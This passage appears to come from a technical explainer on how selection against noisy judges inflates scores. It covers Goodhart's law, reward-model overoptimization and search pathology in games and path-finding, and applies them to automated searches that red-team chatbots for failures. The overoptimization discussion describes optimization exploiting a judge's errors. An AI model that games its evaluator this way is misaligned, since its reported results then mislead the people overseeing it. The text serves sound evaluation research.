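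The normal model predicted that fraction with an average error of about six percentage points. It underestimated how much of the scores was error where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because the normal curve gives such extremes too little probability. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the average prediction error to about three points.

Selection also distorts public rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks on which the top two of 173 models each scored 79.2%. It estimates that selection inflated this score by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. In its analysis, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks.

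A cutoff has the same effect as picking a winner. Suppose an acceptable answer's true score is one standard deviation of judge error below the cutoff for recording a failure. The judge's error averages zero over all scorings of that answer, but Hu and Tang calculate that it averages 1.53 standard deviations over the scorings that cross the cutoff.

### When more selection makes things worse

Goodhart's law is best known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several forms of it. In the regressional form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the normal model. In the extremal form, selection reaches unusual cases where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome,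 since Bayes' rule can correct for it, and the extremal form as harder to anticipate.

The normal model never predicts that more selection will reduce true severity, but a similar decline can occur with reward models, which score answers as people would. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked the answer that a small model scored highest from as many as 60,000 candidates. As the selection became stricter, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors must break the normal model's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was at work.

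Rare but very large errors can produce this pattern. Suppose the judge from the table above also mistakenly gives one answer in 1,000 a score of 10, whatever its severity. Ordinary scores almost never get that high, so one of these answers ranks first whenever any are present, and its severity is zero on average.

| Results scored | Chance that at least one is misread | Expected severity of the winner |
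|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

In this example, a search of 10,000 answers does no better than picking one at random, even though its winning score is far higher.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually only one of them is very large. If the error is independent of the severity and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected severity falls back to the average as the required score rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But if the error is independent, its tail falls off fast enough (as the normal curve's does) and severity has no upper limit, the expected severity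 rises without limit.

Selection can become harmful well before those limits. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a goal with a maximum value and an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. It estimates that selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. Taking the best of 1,000 selects the top 0.1%, well inside that range. If the goal has the heavier tail instead, the score becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores.

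It is uncertain whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues had a reward model score 16,000 generated answers, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the errors aren't heavy-tailed either. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall because the errors depended on the quality of the answer, rather than because they were heavy-tailed.

### When errors are correlated

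Errors can be correlated across answers or with severity, and the consequences differ. An error shared by every answer makes the reported severity wrong but doesn't change the ranking. For example, a written standard that is too strict raises all the scores together. If half of the error variance in the example is shared in this way, only the other half can affect the ranking, and the expected severity of the highest-scoring of 100 answers rises from 1.77 to 2.05.

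Errors shared by a family of similar questions produce false alarms in clusters. Suppose 1,000 tests consist of ten families with 100 variants each, and the judge is either right or wrong about a whole family. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of any false alarm is 1%, compared with 63% if the errors were independent, but when one occurs there are 100 of them. The expected number is one in both cases. A tester who treats those 100 matching failures as independent pieces of evidence will be very confident in a false conclusion.

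Errors that depend on severity can turn the search in the wrong direction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal model to this case. If c is the covariance of severity and error, the share of a high score that is severity becomes

(σₛ² + c) / (σₛ² + σₑ² + 2c)

They assume that severity varies more than error, which keeps this share positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If severity has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, as might happen with a judge that exaggerates trivial slips and misses serious mistakes, the share is −0.25. The scores have a variance of 2, as in the first example, so the best of 100 again averages 3.55. But its expected severity is now −0.89, which is milder than an average answer. The two judges' scores have identical distributions, so the tester can tell which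 judge they have only by checking the answers.

Errors that average zero at every level of severity can still mislead a search. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores very mild and very severe answers perfectly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, a score of 5 or more is over 10,000 times as likely to come from an ordinary answer as from one that deserves it. The expected severity of an answer with such a score is only about 0.4. As the required score rises, the expected severity approaches one, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because ordinary answers near the top of their range need the least error to reach that score. With either limit, a longer search won't lead to the severe answers.

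### What repeated scoring repairs

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the random part of the error. The next table shows the expected severity of the best of 100 when severity and total error have equal variance, for three kinds of judge:

| Judge's error | Scored once | Average of nine scores | Average of unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Half random, half systematic | 1.77 | 2.01 | 2.05 |
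| All systematic | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The first column is the same for all three judges, so a single round of scoring can't distinguish them. A second round can show how much of the error is random, but not how much is systematic. A judge that gives identical scores both times may have no error or only systematic error.

The same distinction applies to rare misreadings. If the judge misreads one in 1,000 answers, and a different one each time, averaging nine scores reduces a false 10 to about 1.1 for an answer of average severity. Taking the median removes the error almost completely, because five of the nine scores would have to be wrong for the median to be a false 10. But if something in the answer causes the misreading, the answer gets a 10 every time.

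Random error can also become systematic when a search reuses its test questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on a reused set of 16 questions than on new questions. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. The error from drawing those particular 16 questions was random at first, but it stayed the same in every round because the search reused them. New questions could reveal this error, which scoring on the same 16 again would have repeated.

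### Where the normal model breaks down

Real scores are often coarser than the model assumes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked a judge for scores from 0 to 100, but the judge used only about 20 different values, and about two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same question were ties. When several answers share the top score, the choice between them is arbitrary, and a wider search may only add more ties.

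True severity often doesn't follow a bell curve. Most answers from a good chatbot have nothing wrong with them, and a few are clearly bad. Suppose 99% of answers have a severity of 0 and 1% have a severity of 3, and the judge's errors are normal with a standard deviation of one. An answer that scores 2 then has about a 4% chance of being a genuine failure. At a score of 3 the chance is 48%, and at 4 it is 95%. Halving every score would be a poor correction here, because scores become much more trustworthy as they rise.

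In this case a wider search helps a great deal. The next table gives the chance that the highest score belongs to a genuine failure, when exactly 1% of the answers are failures:

| Standard deviation of judge error | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 97% |
| 2 | 18% | 37% |

A randomly chosen answer would be a failure 1% of the time, so selection helps even with the noisier judge. But these gains depend on the judge's errors being independent and light-tailed. If the judge also gave one acceptable answer in 1,000 a score far above all the others, a search of 1,000 answers would pick such an answer about 63% of the time.

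## Why deeper search can make decisions worse in games

In the selection described so far, a judge scores a batch of answers and the tester keeps the highest, so selection happens only once. A deep tree search selects repeatedly, because each node's value comes from a choice among noisy values below it. The theory of how this affects errors comes from two-player games. Chess and checkers programs played better the further they looked ahead, and around 1980 Dana Nau and D. F. Beal were independently modelling this effect mathematically. Both found games in which looking further ahead made play worse, as Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) recount in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*. Researchers now call this search pathology. Beal had hoped to show that search reduces error and called his result "disappointing", according to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko in *Search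 versus Knowledge*.

### How minimax chooses a move

In a game between two players, Max and Min, a program usually can't follow every line of play to the end. Instead, it searches a fixed number of moves ahead and uses a formula, called the evaluation function, to estimate how good each position there is for Max. The minimax rule then carries these estimates back up the tree. Each earlier position gets the highest value among its children if it is Max's turn, and the lowest if it is Min's.

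Suppose Max has two moves. The first lets Min choose between positions that score 9 and 2, and the second lets Min choose between positions that score 6 and 5. Min would pick the lower score in each case, so the first move is worth 2 and the second is worth 5. Max should choose the second.

If the search reaches the end of the game, the scores are the real results, so minimax always finds a best move. Otherwise the scores contain errors, and minimax treats them as correct.

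### Nau's theorem

A position is critical if the player to move can win but could also make a losing move. Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, studied very regular games in which every critical position has m right moves and n wrong ones. The evaluation function gives whole-number scores from a fixed range, and its errors are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere. A player who moves at random at a critical position picks a right move with probability m/(m + n).

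Let D(d) be the probability that a minimax search d moves deep picks a right move. The theorem is that, as d grows,

D(d) → m / (m + n)

Searching deeper makes decisions worse for almost every error distribution and all but finitely many values of m and n, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game. With one right move and one wrong move, a very deep search is no better than choosing at random.

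The reason is ties. As the search gets deeper, all the moves at a critical position become more likely to receive the same backed-up value, and the program then has to choose among them at random. A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each position has two moves, and each leaf independently has probability x of getting the highest possible score. At Max's turn a position gets the highest score if at least one child has it, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)². At Min's turn both children must have it, so the search squares the probability. Here is the share of positions with the highest score, for two starting values of x:

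| Levels of minimax | Starting at 50% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 56% | 26% |
| 4 | 65% | 20% |
| 6 | 77% | 14% |
| 8 | 90% | 6% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

After ten levels, either nearly every position has the highest score or nearly none does, depending on whether a position's initial chance of getting that score is above or below a tipping point. The tipping point is 38.2% with two moves per position, 16.5% with ten and 5.6% with 50. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, used this to prove a more general theorem. If every position, however bad, has more than this chance of getting the highest score, ties become certain as the depth grows. The theorem holds even if the scores of neighbouring positions depend on each other to a limited extent.

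### A game of cutting up a board

These theorems rely on assumptions about how the evaluation function errs. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, looked for the same effect in a game with definite rules and an obvious evaluation function. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study how efficiently programs search.

The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The other does the same to what remains, but cuts horizontally. They take turns until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if it is a 1 and loses if it is a 0. Nau marked 38.2% of the squares with a 1, because with any other share one side almost always has a forced win in a long game. The evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board.

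Nau calculated how often minimax finds the winning move when one of the two moves wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left in the game, a search one move deep is right 58.8% of the time. The figure falls to 56.3% at five moves deep, 54.6% at nine, and 50.1% at 13. It jumps to 100% at 14, because the search then scores positions one move from the end, where the scores are accurate enough for perfect play.

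The deeper searches chose worse moves even though they used more accurate scores. Counting 1s works much better near the end of the game, and with three moves left, a search one move deep is right 94.7% of the time.

### A worked example

It is easiest to follow how the error grows in a game where every position is either won or lost. The equations here come from Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*. Each position has two moves, and the evaluation function misjudges 10% of the leaves, independently of each other.

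Each position is won or lost for the player about to move. It is lost if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, and won otherwise. If a share k of positions is lost at every level, then k = (1 − k)², which gives k ≈ 0.382.

Let p be the chance that a lost position looks won, and q the chance that a won position looks lost. At the leaves, both are 0.1.

Start with a lost position one level above the leaves. Both of its children are won for the opponent. The search wrongly takes the position for a win if it misjudges either child, so the new value of p is

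1 − (1 − q)² = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

A won position has at least one child that is lost for the opponent. In 76.4% of won positions exactly one child is lost, and in the other 23.6% both are. With one lost child, the search misses the win if it takes that child for a win and judges the other correctly, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With two lost children it has to misjudge both, which has probability 0.01. The new value of q is therefore

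0.764 × 0.09 + 0.236 × 0.01 = 0.071

Since 38.2% of positions are lost and 61.8% are won, the overall error after one level of minimax is

0.382 × 0.19 + 0.618 × 0.071 = 0.117

The next level repeats the calculation with the new values:

- p = 1 − (1 − 0.071)² = 0.137
- q = 0.764 × 0.19 × 0.929 + 0.236 × 0.19² = 0.143
- overall error = 0.382 × 0.137 + 0.618 × 0.143 = 0.141

So an error of 10% at the leaves has become 11.7% after one level and 14.1% after two.

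A program needs to choose good moves, which isn't quite the same as judging positions correctly. Suppose it has to choose between a child that is lost for the opponent and one that is won for the opponent. It chooses wrongly if it misjudges both. If it misjudges only one, the two look alike and it picks the wrong one half the time. Together these give a probability of (p + q)/2, which appears in the last column:

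| Levels of minimax below the choice | Lost positions that look won | Won positions that look lost | Overall error | Wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 27.5% | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 48.0% | 39.3% | 36.6% |

As the depth increases further, the share of wrong moves approaches one half.

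In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) traced the growth in error to positions where every move loses. With two moves and a leaf error of 10%, one level of search reduces the error to 1% if both moves win and 9% if only one does, but raises it to 19% if both lose, because a mistake about either move makes the position look won. Any game that both players have a chance of winning contains such positions, so Wilson and colleagues expect every interesting game to be pathological in places.

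### Why chess programs gain from depth

In the worked example, a position's value is independent of its neighbours' values except where the rules of winning and losing link them. In real games, nearby positions usually have similar values. A chess player who is a queen ahead, for example, will still be ahead after most moves. Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, proposed in 1982 that this similarity explains why minimax works, according to Sadikov and colleagues.

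Nau tested the idea by changing how the board in Pearl's game is filled. In his version, every branch of the game tree gets a value of +1 or −1 at random. A square is marked 1 if the values along the path to it add up to more than zero. Two squares that share most of their path therefore usually have the same mark. The moves, the winning condition and the evaluation function stay the same. Nau's later figures for the two games, with 13 moves left, are:

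| Moves searched | Right moves, Pearl's game | Right moves, game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 94.7% |
| 9 | 57.0% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

Similarity between neighbouring positions may help because search corrects more errors when alternative moves lead to the same result. Suppose a player is so far behind that, whatever the player does, both of the opponent's replies win. With a leaf error of 10%, the search misjudges each position after the player's move only 1% of the time. Two levels of search therefore reduce the error for the player's own position to about 2%. Such positions are more common when neighbours are similar, whereas in the worked example three-quarters of the won positions have only one winning move.

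Luštrek used the chess program Crafty to check whether chess has this property. Across 450,000 positions from a game, the score after a move was usually close to the score before it.

Pearl accepted that similarity could remove the pathology but doubted that chess has enough of it, since a player can ruin almost any chess position with one bad move. He thought chess avoids the pathology because a blunder can end the game early. A program can reliably judge positions just before such an ending, and a deeper search reaches more of these positions. Nau reports Pearl's calculation that, in a class of games without early endings, the evaluation error has to fall by more than half with each extra level of search to prevent pathology. When Pearl scattered endings at random through the tree, the pathology disappeared. This doesn't conflict with Nau's experiments, which had no early endings, and both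 similarity and early endings may help in chess.

### Finer-grained values

Another explanation is that the models were too crude because they only labeled positions as won or lost. Chess programs give positions scores with many possible values, and a small error in a score matters only when two moves are nearly equal.

Luštrek built a model in which each position's value is a real number close to its parent's, and added normally distributed noise at the leaves. He tried searches up to ten levels deep on 10,000 trees with two moves per position and 1,000 trees with five. The share of wrong moves fell as the search went deeper. It rose with depth only when he confined the values to a range so narrow that they couldn't spread out properly around their parents' values.

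That model also has similar neighbours, so we can't tell from it which property removed the pathology. In his doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, Luštrek (2007) describes a model in which nearby positions have independent values, and it isn't pathological either. When he converted this model to wins and losses, he concluded that the older models had gone wrong by treating the evaluation error unrealistically. In *Why Minimax Works*, Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) argue that errors are less likely in deeper searches, and that this alone is enough to remove the pathology.

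In Pearl's game, the evaluation function also improves towards the end, but deeper search still makes decisions worse. The error therefore has to fall fast enough to outweigh the damage done by minimax. Pearl's calculation suggests that in a game like his, the error would have to more than halve at every level.

The thesis also explains how minimax can reduce noise. Suppose two positions are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.83, and a deeper search repeats this reduction. But minimax also shrinks the range of values in the tree. If the evaluation function has only a few possible values, the tree soon behaves like one with only wins and losses.

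### The bias in a chess endgame

The higher of those two scores is also 0.56 too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, and Sadikov and colleagues found that it can hide the benefit of searching deeper.

Sadikov and colleagues used the chess endgame in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. It has 28,056 distinct positions, and a database gives the exact number of moves White needs to force checkmate from each. They added normally distributed errors to these numbers and ran minimax up to 32 levels deep, so they could compare every backed-up value with the true one.

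Searching deeper hardly improved the values and often made them worse, even though neighbouring positions in this endgame are similar and there are plenty of opportunities to blunder. The search consistently made the values too low because White chooses the move that seems to give the fastest checkmate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Black chooses the highest value, but this doesn't correct the bias because the values Black chooses from are already too low. Most of the bias appeared in the first two levels of search.

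A bias that affects every move about equally doesn't change which move looks best. When Sadikov and colleagues corrected for this bias, the backed-up values were clearly more accurate than the original ones, as long as the initial errors had a standard deviation below three moves. They also had White play out 25,233 positions against perfect defence. When the errors were below that limit, White needed fewer extra moves as the search got deeper, until the improvement levelled off. With a standard deviation of five moves or more, White couldn't force checkmate within the 50 moves allowed.

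The bias explains why a deeper search can give less accurate values and still choose better moves. It doesn't explain the results for Pearl's game, because Nau counted right and wrong moves there, and adding the same amount to every value wouldn't have changed the count.

### Branching, similarity and granularity

Some of these explanations overlap, since a game can have similar neighbours, early endings and fine-grained scores at once. *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues, 2007) jointly examined the number of moves per position, the similarity of neighbours and the number of possible scores. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brought the competing explanations together in a larger study of simulated games and three real ones.

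Their simulations showed that pathology is more likely, and more severe, in three conditions:

- The branching factor is high. With more moves to choose from, an extreme error is more likely to decide the choice.
- Local similarity is low, so a position's value says little about the values of its neighbours.
- The evaluation function has low granularity, meaning that it can give only a few different scores. Ties are then more common.

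These factors interact. Wilson and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, report that when neighbouring values are independent, the number of possible scores needed to avoid pathology grows exponentially with the branching factor. Far fewer scores are enough when neighbouring values are similar. Nau and colleagues found that early endings can count as a special case of local similarity.

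The experiments on real games followed the same trends, and Nau and colleagues concluded that pathology is more common than researchers had thought. Zuckerman and colleagues report that in two chess endgames, deeper search helped overall but was harmful in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. They describe kalah, an African game of moving seeds between pits, as the first real game known to be pathological throughout, once players have enough moves to choose from each turn. The experiment used simplified rules for kalah, which included a fixed game length and allowed moves from empty pits. The third game was a sliding-tile puzzle, which has no opponent.

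### Changing the backup rule

If minimax amplifies errors, a different backup rule might not. Pearl suggested treating each score as the probability that Max wins, and combining the scores as if they were independent. At Max's turn, the position's value is the probability that at least one move wins:

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂)

At Min's turn, Max has to win whichever move Min chooses, so the value is P₁ × P₂. This method, called the product rule, uses information that minimax discards. Suppose Max is comparing two positions, each with two moves available on Max's turn. The moves have winning chances of 0.6 and 0.5 in the first position, and 0.6 and 0.1 in the second. Minimax gives both positions 0.6. The product rule gives them 0.80 and 0.64, so it favours the position with two good options.

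Nau tried the product rule on Pearl's game and found no pathology. With 13 moves left, the product rule's share of right moves rose from 62.0% when searching one move deep to 67.7% when searching 11 moves deep, while minimax's share fell to 52.1%. On the game with similar neighbours, the two rules differed by no more than 1.3%.

The advantage was much smaller over whole games. Nau had the two rules play each other 3,200 times at each search depth, on boards that take ten moves to play out, and the product rule won between 47.8% and 54.0% of the games. With an improved evaluation function, its best result was 54.9%. A better move wins the game only if the player doesn't lose the advantage later. On such small boards, both players also play perfectly after the first few moves. Nau modelled this for searches six moves deep, where the product rule is right 68.4% of the time with ten moves left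 and minimax 65.0%. The model predicted that the product rule would win 53.9% of games, and it won 54.0%.

Wilson and colleagues proposed error-minimizing minimax, which stops relying on deeper search wherever that search would increase the error. For each position the program does the following:

1. Score the position directly with the evaluation function, and note how often that function is wrong.
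2. Search below the position, and calculate the error of the backed-up value from the errors of its children.
3. Keep whichever value has the lower error.

In their example, every direct score has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the program looks two moves ahead. One branch leads to a position where both of the opponent's moves appear to lose. Searching that position raises the chance of error to 19%, so the program keeps the direct score. The other branch leads to a position where the opponent appears to have a winning move. Searching that position lowers the chance of error to 9%, so the program keeps the searched value. The value at the root then has a 9.1% chance of being wrong, compared with 17.3% if the program had relied on search everywhere.

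Zuckerman and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 boards of Pearl's game with an evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time. At a depth of seven, the method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. It also beat minimax at kalah at every depth they tried.

The method has practical problems. It requires an estimate of how often the evaluation function is wrong, and for kalah, Zuckerman and colleagues found a usable value, 20%, by trial and error. It also assumes that errors are independent, but an evaluation function that misjudges a position will often misjudge the positions that follow from it, so the calculated error can be far too low.

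Error-minimizing minimax is also slower because it can't use alpha-beta pruning, which saves chess programs a great deal of work by skipping branches that can't affect the minimax value. It needs the errors from those branches, so it won't search as deeply in the same time. The kalah experiment didn't measure this disadvantage because both methods searched to the same depth.

### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

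Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that more search can make decisions worse in Monte Carlo tree search too. The result could have been different, because this method usually backs up averages instead of maximums and minimums, and it doesn't search every branch equally.

They needed games that were too large to search completely but in which they still knew the right move, so they built the tree from the top down and decided whether each position was won or lost as the search reached it. If a position is lost for the player to move, every move from it loses. If it is won, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. At γ = 0 no move is ever a mistake, and at γ = 1 every won position has exactly one winning move.

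To see how realistic this is, Nguyen and Ramanujan measured critical rates in chess with the program Stockfish 13. They used searches 20 levels deep as a stand-in for the true result and calculated the share of alternative moves in each position that would change the outcome. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of positions. After 36 moves (18 by each player), most positions had rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9. So chess has many positions with only a few good moves, but also large regions where almost any move will do. The model is simpler because it uses the same rate throughout a game.

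Their theorem concerns the constant c in the UCB rule, which sets how strongly the search favors branches it has rarely tried. If γ is 1 and the search examines N positions, it is pathological whenever

c ≥ √( N³ / (2 × ln N) )

This is true even if the evaluation function is perfect. But the constant c has to be very large, about 330 for a search of 100 positions and 233,000 for one of 10,000. With c that large, the average scores no longer influence where the search goes, so it fills the tree level by level.

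Averages then become almost useless for choosing a move. With two moves per position and γ at 1, we can work out how many of the positions below each of Max's moves are really won for Max:

| Levels below the move | Below the right move | Below the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 33.4% | 33.3% |

The right move leads to exactly one more won position than the other move at each level. Since each level has twice as many positions as the one above, the difference in the share of won positions halves with every level. The deep levels also count most in the average because they hold most of the positions, so the two moves end up looking nearly the same. If the search completed every level, the right move would still be slightly ahead. But a search usually stops partway through a level, and chance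 differences in which positions it has reached can easily outweigh such a small lead.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of a wrong choice goes to zero as the number of rounds grows without limit, if c and the depth of the tree stay fixed. In the new theorem, c grows with the size of the search, so the two results don't contradict each other.

In Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower values of c than the theorem requires. They used trees 50 levels deep and gave the search evaluation scores drawn from Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and compared how often the search found a correct move with budgets from 10 to 100,000 rounds.

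When γ was 1, larger search budgets led to worse decisions at every setting tested. When γ was 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and high values of c. When γ was 0.5, it almost never happened. The results for γ = 1 also held in trees 200 and 2,000 levels deep, and when the scores came from a program for the board game Othello. Ordinary minimax had the same problem in these games, mostly when γ was 0.7 or more.

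These results partly agree with the 2010 study. A high critical rate means that neighbouring positions often have opposite values, so local similarity is low. But the pathology appeared even with fine-grained evaluation scores, so having more possible scores doesn't always prevent it. On Pearl's original game, Monte Carlo tree search showed few signs of pathology, though the boards had to be small enough to fit in memory.

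In these games, more exploration can make decisions worse, although earlier researchers had suggested it as a remedy when Monte Carlo tree search settles on a bad move. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the same happens in real applications, and whether replacing the UCB rule would help. They advise plotting decision quality against the search budget before relying on a larger budget.

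## Choosing how deep to search for failures

A failure search usually has no opponent trying to keep the score down. In minimax, Max tends to pick overestimates and Min underestimates, so the error changes direction from one level to the next. A searcher that maximizes at every level always pushes the error upwards.

A failure search also keeps its leaves, because the recorded failures are its result, while a chess program discards the tree once it has chosen a move. An evaluator error that favors the wrong branch wastes some of the search budget, but an error at a leaf puts a false failure in the findings.

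### Maximizing at every level

With maximum backup, a branch's score is the highest score of any leaf below it. A complete search of a tree with ten children per node and three levels therefore picks the same winner as best-of-N sampling from the same 1,000 leaves. Depth inflates the score only because it adds leaves. If all the answers are equally severe and the judge's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one, the winning score in a tree with ten children per node is too high by an average of 1.54 after one level, 2.51 after two, 3.24 after three and 3.85 after four.

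Yes-or-no verdicts lead to ties, as coarse scores did in Nau's games. Suppose every answer is acceptable, but the judge wrongly records a failure 5% of the time. With ten children per node, the chance that a branch has a recorded failure one level down is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Two levels down it is 99.4%. Nearly every branch then has the highest possible score, and the searcher must choose among them at random. Without Min there is no tipping point, and any false-positive rate above zero eventually produces ties. Lowering the rate to 1% delays them by only about one level.

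The target samples its replies, so it may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) uses the standard rule for trees with random outcomes, which takes the maximum over the choices the searcher controls and the probability-weighted average over the outcomes it doesn't. Suppose a question gets a bad answer 10% of the time, and a bad answer scores 1 and a good one 0. Over ten replies, the expected average is 0.1, but the maximum will be 1 in 65% of cases. The maximum is appropriate if a single bad reply counts as a failure of the target, while a tester who wants to know how often the target fails needs the average.

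### Pathology in puzzles and path-finding

According to Luštrek's *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, Vadim Bulitko and colleagues published the first example of pathology in single-agent search in 2003. They built a tree two levels deep, with two choices at each node, and searched it for the lowest cost, where a search for failures would look for the highest failure score. A search one level deep chose wrongly 46.1% of the time, and a search two levels deep chose wrongly 48.6% of the time.

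Luštrek traced the difference to the costs of the options in each branch. The right branch led to one low-cost option and one with a much higher cost, while the wrong branch led to two options with nearly the same cost. When two options are close in cost, either can get a low estimate by luck, so taking the minimum lowered the wrong branch's estimate more. When Luštrek made the cost of one option in the wrong branch much higher, the deeper search's error fell to 39.1% and the pathology disappeared.

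A failure search can make the same mistake. Suppose one branch has one question of severity 1 and nine of severity 0, while another has ten questions of severity 0.9. The first branch contains the worst failure. But if the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one, the first branch's highest score averages 1.75, compared with 2.44 for the second.

The tree was artificial, so *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2006) tested for the effect on five maps from commercial computer games. Their program crossed a map with obstacles by looking a set number of moves ahead, estimating the remaining distance as if nothing were in the way, walking to the most promising square and searching again. It learned by raising estimates that turned out to be too low. They gave it 1,000 problems at each depth from one to ten, and more than 60% showed some pathology. In their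 follow-up, *Thinking Too Much*, which used only long routes, over 90% did.

These figures can overstate pathology, because a problem counted as pathological if results got worse at any of the nine steps from one depth to the next, which can happen by chance. When the program chose single moves from 188 random squares per problem, 42.2% of the problems were pathological, but only 4.3% were once Luštrek and Bulitko ignored increases in error of up to 9%. For complete journeys, the same allowance lowered the figure only from 61.5% to 57.7%, so most of that pathology wasn't due to chance.

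Nor did it come mainly from the maps. Only 3.9% of squares were places where looking one move further changed a right choice into a wrong one. Two features of the program mattered more. Shallow searches revisited squares more often and so gained more from learning. Deep searches also had fewer chances to correct themselves, because the program walked d moves before it searched again. The two experiments measured how often deeper search increased the share of wrong moves:

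| Version of the experiment | Pathological problems, 2006 | Pathological problems, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 57.7% | 93.7% |
| Errors measured without learning | 20.2% | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 13.1% | 34.7% |

(Only the 2006 figures include the 9% allowance.) The bottom row is relevant to testing chatbots, because a searcher that plans five turns and sends them all without reading the replies commits itself in the same way. It should plan again after each reply.

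Luštrek and Bulitko also suspected the optimizer's curse. Their distance estimates were always too low, so a deeper search had more chances to find a square with an especially bad estimate. To test this, they reversed the errors, making every estimate too high by the same amount. The share of problems with longer routes at greater depth fell only from 92.8% to 86.2%, and the share in which this happened at four or more steps rose from 18% to about 55%. But the routes were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. The direction of the error therefore greatly affected route length, but the experiment is weak evidence that it caused the pathology. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek describes path-finding pathology as common but not very strong.

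A judge's errors are harmless to a failure search if it misses some failures but never marks an acceptable answer as a failure. The highest-scoring answer then can't be an acceptable one, although the search may overlook many failures.

Searching deeper can lead to worse moves when scores are coarse, as it did in the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. In *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams calculated the true number of moves to the solution from all 181,440 solvable positions, added random errors and compared searches one and five levels deep. The deeper search made more wrong moves when the estimates could take fewer than about ten values, and fewer wrong moves otherwise. The threshold will differ for other problems, but a yes-or-no judge has only two values, which puts it at the end of the range where deeper search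 did worse.

In *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, Tavčar (2012) studied trees in which every level takes the maximum, as in a failure search. He generated 10,000 trees for each combination of branching factor, number of possible scores and similarity between neighbours. Deeper search did worst with many branches, coarse scores and dissimilar neighbours, the same conditions that make minimax pathological. Similarity mattered most, and the pathology mostly disappeared when neighbouring leaves had very similar values, even with many branches.

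### When one branch is noisier than another

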